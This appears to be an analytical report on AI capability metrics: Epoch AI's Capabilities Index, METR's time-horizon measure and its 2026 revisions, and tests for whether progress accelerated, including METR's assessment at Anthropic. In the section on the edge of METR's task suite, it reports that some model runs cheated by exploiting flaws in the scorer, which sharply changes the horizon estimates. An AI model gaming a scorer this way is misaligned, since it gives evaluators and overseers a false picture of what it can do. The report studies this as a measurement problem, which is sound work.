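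This produces thousands of complete solutions, each with a value for every model and benchmark. A model's ECI is its average value across these solutions, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because every solution sets them at exactly 130 and 150. Any other model's interval therefore shows the uncertainty about its position relative to those two.

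Epoch can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, by counting the solutions in which it scores higher. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking alone would place Astra above both without showing that its lead over Fable 5.1 is much more certain. These probabilities assume the equation is right, so they don't include the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to describe the models.

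The revision also treats noise more carefully. Epoch AI now estimates a separate noise level, σ_b, for each benchmark, and assumes that a score's standard deviation around its expected value μ is:

standard deviation = 2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

If σ_b is 0.10, a typical error is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50% and about 4 when it is 95%. Scores from an erratic benchmark therefore influence the index less than scores from a consistent one.

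A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to appear in the index. Under the older rule, a model could qualify with four scores near zero, which would have made its position on the scale very imprecise. The revision changed the index scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

### One entry per model

The early edition listed each reasoning-effort setting separately, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without thinking and 142.5 with a large thinking allowance. Epoch now publishes one value per model, using the model's best result on each benchmark at any setting.

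This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it favors models tested in many settings, because each extra attempt is another chance of a lucky high score. A model's best results may also come from different settings on different benchmarks, so its published score can describe a combination that no customer uses. Anyone who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off tested something well below the level its index entry suggests.

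### The newest records

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

Both are above the line that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models with data up to 1 September. Extending the line to early September, when OpenAI began to release Astra, gives about 165. Extending it to 9 November gives about 168, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setter on that date runs from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of this interval, but it could be just inside or just outside, because Epoch calculated the interval with the old method and the new method typically moves a score by about a point.

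A single late record can change a simple estimate of the rate considerably. Using Fable 5.2 instead of Claude Fable 5 as the end point raises the rate since o1-mini from nearly 15 points a year to about 17. Bogaart and colleagues stress that Fable 5.2 is just one data point, and a proper test for a change of slope, which a later section covers, needs more than two end points.

### Why new benchmarks look too hard

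Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates are somewhat too high for the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, where the S-curve is almost flat.

Suppose that the best models have a capability of 150 and score 1% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.2. The equation predicts these scores for different difficulties:

| Assumed difficulty | Predicted score | Distance from the actual 1% |
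|---|---|---|
| 160 | 11.9% | 10.9 points |
| 170 | 1.8% | 0.8 points |
| 190 | 0.03% | 0.97 points |

The correct difficulty here is about 173. A least-squares fit rules out 160, because an estimate 13 points too low produces a large error in the predicted score. But an estimate of 190, which is 17 points too high, produces almost no error, so it fits about as well as 170. The slope is just as uncertain. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same score of 1% would imply a difficulty of about 196.

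If scores aren't corrected for broken tasks, the fit can also overestimate a benchmark's difficulty, because the equation assumes that a sufficiently capable model can reach 100%. Epoch found fatal errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some of the benchmark's apparent difficulty came from points that no model could have earned.

Forecasters should therefore be careful in interpreting the gap between today's best model and the hardest benchmark. Part of this gap may disappear without any progress in AI, once a few models score well enough to show how difficult the benchmark is.

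### Why old scores change

Because model scores and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, a new result for one model can change the score of another that nobody has retested. If a strong new model does unexpectedly well on a hard benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty may fall. The scores of older models tested on it then fall slightly too, because solving a few of its tasks now counts for less.

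The anchors also affect scores, because the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points by definition. If new data make that distance 5% smaller relative to other distances, it stays at 20 points and the others grow. A model that was 12 points above GPT-5 would then be 12.6 points above it.

Scores from different editions show how large the changes can be. The June 2026 figures come from the news site ProPakistani, which reported Claude Fable 5's record. The first figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI.

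| Model | Earlier edition | Table of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June 2026) | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June 2026) | 162.5 |
| o3 | 144.3 (high effort only) | 147.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 (with thinking) | 146.9 |

The changes for the first three models are between one and two points. They are larger for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably in part because Epoch had meanwhile started combining each model's best results across settings.

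Mixing scores from different editions can distort a trend. The September scores for o3 and Claude Fable 5 imply that the frontier rose by 13.4 points a year between the two models. Using o3's score from the early edition instead raises the rate to 15.9. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should give the date of the edition as well as the name of the model.

### Is one number enough?

The most basic objection to the index is that capability has more than one dimension. A model can be excellent at programming and mediocre at interpreting images, and no single number can represent both facts.

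Ho and colleagues accept this and test how much it matters. If one number were enough, the equation would predict each model's score on each benchmark apart from random noise. It predicts the scores fairly well, with an average R² between predicted and actual results of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25.

Some of the remaining errors depend on which company made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming test from the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than the equation predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

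Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component gives positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half of the variation, so it resembles a general capability. The second, called "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at operating software but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

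This second dimension is only borderline significant when compared with random data, but later results are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude are stronger in software engineering than their general scores suggest. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general scores.

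Differences in what two models do well matter most when their overall scores are close. The index's ranking of models depends on how many programming, mathematics and vision tests Epoch includes. The rate of progress depends less on the mix of tests, as the 100 fits with missing benchmarks showed.

### What the general factor might be

It's not obvious why one number works as well as it does, but Epoch's analysis of Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but benchmark scores still rise together because customers want all the skills and developers work on them at the same time.

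How well the trend applies to a particular tool depends on which of the two is true. In the deep world, when the index rises by 14 points, AI should get better at almost every task, including tasks that no developer has thought about. In the contingent world, it should improve only where developers have invested, so performance on a specialised task in veterinary medicine, for example, could stay the same while the index rose.

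Epoch sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's success with code has not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. A direct test would check whether scores on a new benchmark of something unusual follow the general factor. This test would be hard for outsiders to run, because they don't know what is in the training data and so can't tell what counts as unusual for a model.

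### Adding people to the scale

The limits of a single score are clearer when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and on simple visual physics puzzles, but they do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale gives each benchmark only one difficulty, so it can't show that GPQA is harder than ARC-AGI for people but easier for these models.

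An extension of the index by researchers outside Epoch therefore replaces C_m with four abilities and gives each benchmark a separate weight for each ability. The researchers named each ability based on the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. The version with four abilities predicts left-out scores much better than the version with one. The extension also includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

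In the summer of 2026, the best models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In fluid intelligence, they probably outperformed average people but were still below experts, and in agentic capabilities they were roughly level with skilled generalists. A single score would average over these differences.

The four abilities are much less certain than the general factor. The data fill only 6% of the possible combinations, and repeated fits at first produced different sets of abilities. To get a stable set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence. The human lead in legacy question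 answering means little, because nobody had run those old tests on the newest models.

Epoch's own index avoids the conflict by leaving out human performance. It rates how hard tasks are for AI models, so a score of 174 places Claude Fable 5.2 relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 but not relative to a human professional. METR's time horizon starts with how long skilled people take to do each task.

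## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by the length of human tasks

METR's chart is famous outside the field partly because hours of skilled human work are easy to picture, but the time horizon is also easy to misread.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, partly because they often write the code in one go. Each task also has to be one connected piece of work, so METR describes a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

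### Timing the people

Version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, where the aim is to optimise machine-learning code. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours.

METR times paid professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and an automatic scorer grades both the human and AI attempts. A task typically gets about four human attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful ones. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because it gives more weight to the slow attempt.

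These people have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the code might finish much sooner.

METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate of how long each one takes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five.

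### The curve and its slope

METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2. This is the same S-shaped logistic curve as in the previous sections, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. It also gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that twenty variants of one problem don't dominate the result.

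Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 0.25, so 0.25^(1/β) must equal 27 ÷ 289, or 0.093. Taking logarithms gives 1/β = 1.71, so β is about 0.58. The table applies this slope to other success rates and compares it with a steeper slope of 1.

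| Success rate | Task length if β = 0.58 | Task length if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours | 19 hours |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 3 minutes |

With the shallow slope, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by only 1.5, compared with 2 for the steeper slope. A model with the shallow slope sometimes completes a very long task and sometimes fails at a short one, which matters a great deal to anyone who can't easily check the output. Its headline horizon is nearly five hours, but for users who need it to be right nine times out of ten, the horizon is seven minutes.

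The ends of the table are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result. It has no tasks longer than 30 hours to test the 20% figure. The slope of 0.58 is probably a little too low, because METR calculated both horizons before it found the error described below, which made its curves too shallow.

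A model with a 50% success rate falls between solving half of the tasks every time and solving every task half the time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across models. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Running a model again after it fails therefore helps less than it would if each run had an independent 50% chance of success.

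### New tasks, different slope

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days in their March 2025 paper. METR later added models to the series, and by January 2026 the figure was 196 days. For version 1.1, METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and revised 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

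| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely reflects the new tasks, because METR couldn't rerun the oldest models and reused their original values. In the other two rows, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, although no model had changed. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR remeasured fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. These changes make the trend line steeper, which shortens the doubling time.

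METR also switched testing software, but this accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties from the original ones. The original suite had no strict rule for which tasks belonged in it, so there is no basis for calling either slope correct.

The starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. Within version 1.1, measuring the trend since 2024 instead of since 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Progress may have sped up around 2024, but the shorter window also contains fewer models, so one unusually good release has more influence on the estimate. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but no interval for the one since 2024.

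### At the edge of the suite

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The procedure had penalized the square of β, a common way to prevent extreme estimates, and the penalty made every curve too shallow.

A curve that is too shallow makes a strong model's horizon too long and a weak model's too short. Suppose the data fix a strong model's success rate at 80% for two-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at about 17 hours with a slope of 0.65, and at about 20 hours with a slope of 0.60. A weak model fails most tasks, so its 50% point lies at shorter task lengths, and a shallower curve puts that point too far back. The mistake therefore made the trend line slightly too steep.

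A related problem remains after the correction. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the model's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, that horizon fell to 9 hours. The model had actually failed very easy tasks occasionally, and the logistic curve can only fit such failures by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. With the altered data, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

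METR tried about ten other ways to fit the curve. The reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on left-out task families used a single slope for all models, so some of the differences between models' slopes are probably noise.

The selection of tasks affects the estimate more than the curve does. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, while most models' estimates change by only 5 to 10%. The five RE-Bench tasks explain most of the drop for Opus 4.6, which succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is very good at optimisation.

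METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the upper end is so high because the task suite was nearly saturated, with Opus 4.6 solving some of the hardest tasks available. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee concludes that this apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

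In May 2026, METR stopped giving an exact figure for the leading model. It reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and counts only five tasks of 16 hours or longer. In practice, the time horizon is limited by the longest task for which METR has a working scorer and a believable human time, although it was supposed to have no ceiling because human tasks can be any length.

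The time horizon also depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if their scores were accepted. Counting them as failures can understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the same tasks without cheating. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

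### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

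By 5 March, Cotra thought these numbers were much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raises her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She doesn't rely on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which she considers too noisy to take literally. Her main evidence from the test is that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the test's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, although it solved only four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

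Both of her forecasts are close to a simple extrapolation. The table starts from the version 1.1 value for Opus 4.5, 320 minutes in late November 2025, and extends it to the end of 2026 at each of METR's three rates.

| Doubling time | Estimated from models | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 22 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 45 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 124 hours |

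Cotra's January median is near the first row, and her March guess is near the third. METR's January update had already included all three rates, so the difference between her two forecasts is mostly about which years of data to trust. Her 80th percentile in January, 40 hours, was below even the middle row, and her interval was too narrow given how much the rate depends on the starting date.

Cotra also doubts that the measure still makes sense at such lengths. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the one before. On a month-long project, though, a team can write a design document, divide the work and build the pieces in parallel. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. She thinks this probably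 won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well could take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would give a month of easily divided work a much lower value than a month of work that can't be divided.

### Does twice the time mean twice the step?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. In their fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which human time only partly predicts.

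They found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both tenfold increases as equal steps.

To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. Their estimates scored better than a straight-line fit on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4 and affects recent ones less.

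The same analysis also gives METR's trend line unexpected support. The statistical fit gives each model an ability score before converting it into minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these unconverted scores, the results almost matched the horizons from the straight-line method, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. The line on METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR's fit, like the ECI's, doesn't use release dates.

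A second reanalysis concerns the human task times, which METR's method treats as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with public code, carries this uncertainty through to the final results. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

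The doubling time is stable because, as Kwa and colleagues explained, an error shared by all the models shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

Other errors bias the horizons in opposite directions. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but the people who gave up might have needed longer than those who finished. Allowing for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Because the estimates of task length are noisy, the tasks rated longest are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the strongest models look better than they are.

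METR tried to measure this second effect by adding more noise to the human times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to times with no noise. It estimated a reduction of about 30% for leading models, but couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%. If both central estimates are right, the two effects roughly cancel for a leading model, but that would be a coincidence and not a reason to trust the published number of hours.

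One bias could change the slope of the trend, because stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. Their quick times would understate the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. The forum post's author couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

### The update of November 2026

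METR needed longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published an update with a new suite, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were still weaker on tasks that called for judgement.

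The reported doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or roughly tenfold growth a year. It falls between version 1.1's estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, so it does not by itself suggest a new acceleration. It is nearly twice as fast as the doubling time of about seven months that METR published in March 2025. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which would make the pace look almost unchanged since 2025.

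Neither comparison is safe, because the tasks are different. Version 1.1 had a third more tasks than the original suite, most of them from the same collection, and this shortened the doubling time by a fifth. A suite with much longer tasks could change it more. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that there is no reason to assume in advance that the nearly straight relationship between human time and AI difficulty continues for longer tasks. Difficulty could again barely rise with task length between, say, 40 and 200 hours. Models would then appear to gain several doublings quickly with little real improvement, just as they could between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty rose steeply instead, steady progress would look like a slowdown.

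Timing people is also much harder at these lengths. Four attempts at a two-hour task take a day of a professional's working time, while four attempts at a 200-hour task take about five months, and some of those attempts will fail. A suite of very long tasks is therefore likely to depend heavily on estimates. The update has an appendix on how METR estimated difficulty and timed people.

METR now also has a combined index, the MCI. A general ability scale, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't require measuring how long people take on every task, so evaluators can keep using it when those measurements are too expensive. However, its scores aren't in hours, a familiar unit.

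### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The strongest objections to the time horizon concern the tasks and the human times, and have little to do with curve fitting. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of people close to METR. Unrealistic tasks are the more serious problem because they affect what the trend measures, while the sampling bias would mostly shift the horizons up or down.

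METR had listed many of the differences itself. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves out work that depends on taste or value judgements. The tasks don't involve cooperating or competing with anyone. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

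The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields but at very different levels, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time isn't a useful measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own attempt with video understanding, where the time a task took people had little to do with whether the AI succeeded. They also cite another group that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The relationship is strong overall on METR's software tasks, so the criticism applies only to extending the chart to other kinds of work.

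A reader can therefore use the growth in METR's time horizon as a rough guide for updating the findings of an older study of short, well-specified programming tasks, but not for a study of how a chatbot talks with patients.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the gap is growing even within AI research. Using figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, he finds that real tasks are messier than METR's and that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Part of that difference may be due to errors in the extrapolations, since METR could no longer measure the leading models with its old task suite during those months.

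## Did progress speed up in 2026? Measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A change in the rate of progress makes a large difference within a few years. In a simple extrapolation from October 2025, Ho and colleagues expected three more improvements the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 by October 2028. At twice that rate, models would improve that much by April 2027. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That month, OpenAI published figures on how well its AI agents do the company's own research, and one critic used them to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate progress.

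### How to find a bend in a trend line

The usual test fits two curves to the same models. One is a straight line. The other bends once, at a date t₀ called the breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Before the breakpoint the slope is b, and afterwards it is b + c, so c is the change in the rate of progress.

The bent line never fits worse, because it has two extra numbers to adjust, t₀ and c. Analysts therefore penalise each extra number. A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower value is better:

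BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of their squared distances from the fitted line, and k is the number of fitted parameters, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one. With 20 models, the bent line is preferred only if it reduces S by more than about 26%.

A stricter check is to fit both curves without the newest models, then see which curve better predicts those models' scores. A curve whose bend only fits noise usually predicts them poorly.

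An analyst needs more later models to detect a smaller change. Suppose the frontier was rising by 14 ECI points a year, a new record-setter comes out every two months, and models typically fall about 3 points above or below the line. If the analyst knows the old line and the breakpoint exactly, the standard error of c, the change in slope, is 3 divided by the square root of Σt², where t is each new model's time since the breakpoint in years. The last two columns give the change in slope as a multiple of its standard error. By convention, values above 2 are considered unlikely to be due to chance.

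| Models since the breakpoint | Months | Standard error of c | If the rate doubles | If the rate rises by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 2.2 |

A doubling in the rate of progress becomes detectable after three models, or half a year, while a 30% increase takes six models, or a full year. In practice both take longer to detect, because the analyst has to estimate the old rate and usually chooses the breakpoint after seeing the data.

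Ho and colleagues list detecting rapid accelerations as one of three uses for their method. They have in mind the acceleration that some forecasters expect once AI automates AI research.

Early signs of faster progress can be right even when the evidence is thin. METR noted in its original time-horizon paper that the doubling time might have dropped to three to five months in 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. Using a larger set of tasks, METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, at the fast end of that range.

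### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, places a breakpoint in the growth of frontier ECI scores in April 2024. After that date, frontier scores rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated the investigation with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then fitted each curve to only the early models, predicted the next six months, added one more model and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first prediction used models up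 to June 2024.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across the measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The higher start may explain why the ECI breakpoint is in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model in Epoch's table. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher scores.

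Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It couldn't isolate the cause either, because developers also began using more computation for each answer and training more heavily by trial and error (reinforcement learning) around the same time.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't concentrated on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did show faster progress consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and trial-and-error training works well. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

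### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Many models have come out since the 2024 bend. A further acceleration in 2026 would be much harder to see from outside, because AI companies finish models months before they release them, if they release them at all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data.

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in his newsletter thezvi, writes that METR could examine benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing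 power, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code people merged. Anthropic refused a few requests.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. METR had more access than any outside critic, but readers have to trust much of its reasoning without seeing the evidence.

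The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the past year's benchmark progress matched that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

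The interval covers only chance variation under one method of analysis. When METR changed the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Taking the redacted evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has been roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

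### What the unreleased models add

The data from public models alone fit a single jump about as well as a faster rate of progress. In its statement on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only 1.0 point above the line, within the normal scatter.

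If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, Anthropic's later record-setting models should stay about 6 points above the old trend line, whereas if the rate of progress changed, they should move further away from it. One model isn't enough to tell which happened. thezvi says a one-off jump is a valid reading of the public models, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out.

The Indian Express reports that three of those models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A breakpoint test needs later data points like these.

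Mixing released and unreleased models can, however, make progress look faster than it is. If an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of their training, the newest shift to the left on the chart. At 14 points a year, a three-month shift makes a model look 3.5 points better than the trend. A trend line therefore needs the same kind of date for every model.

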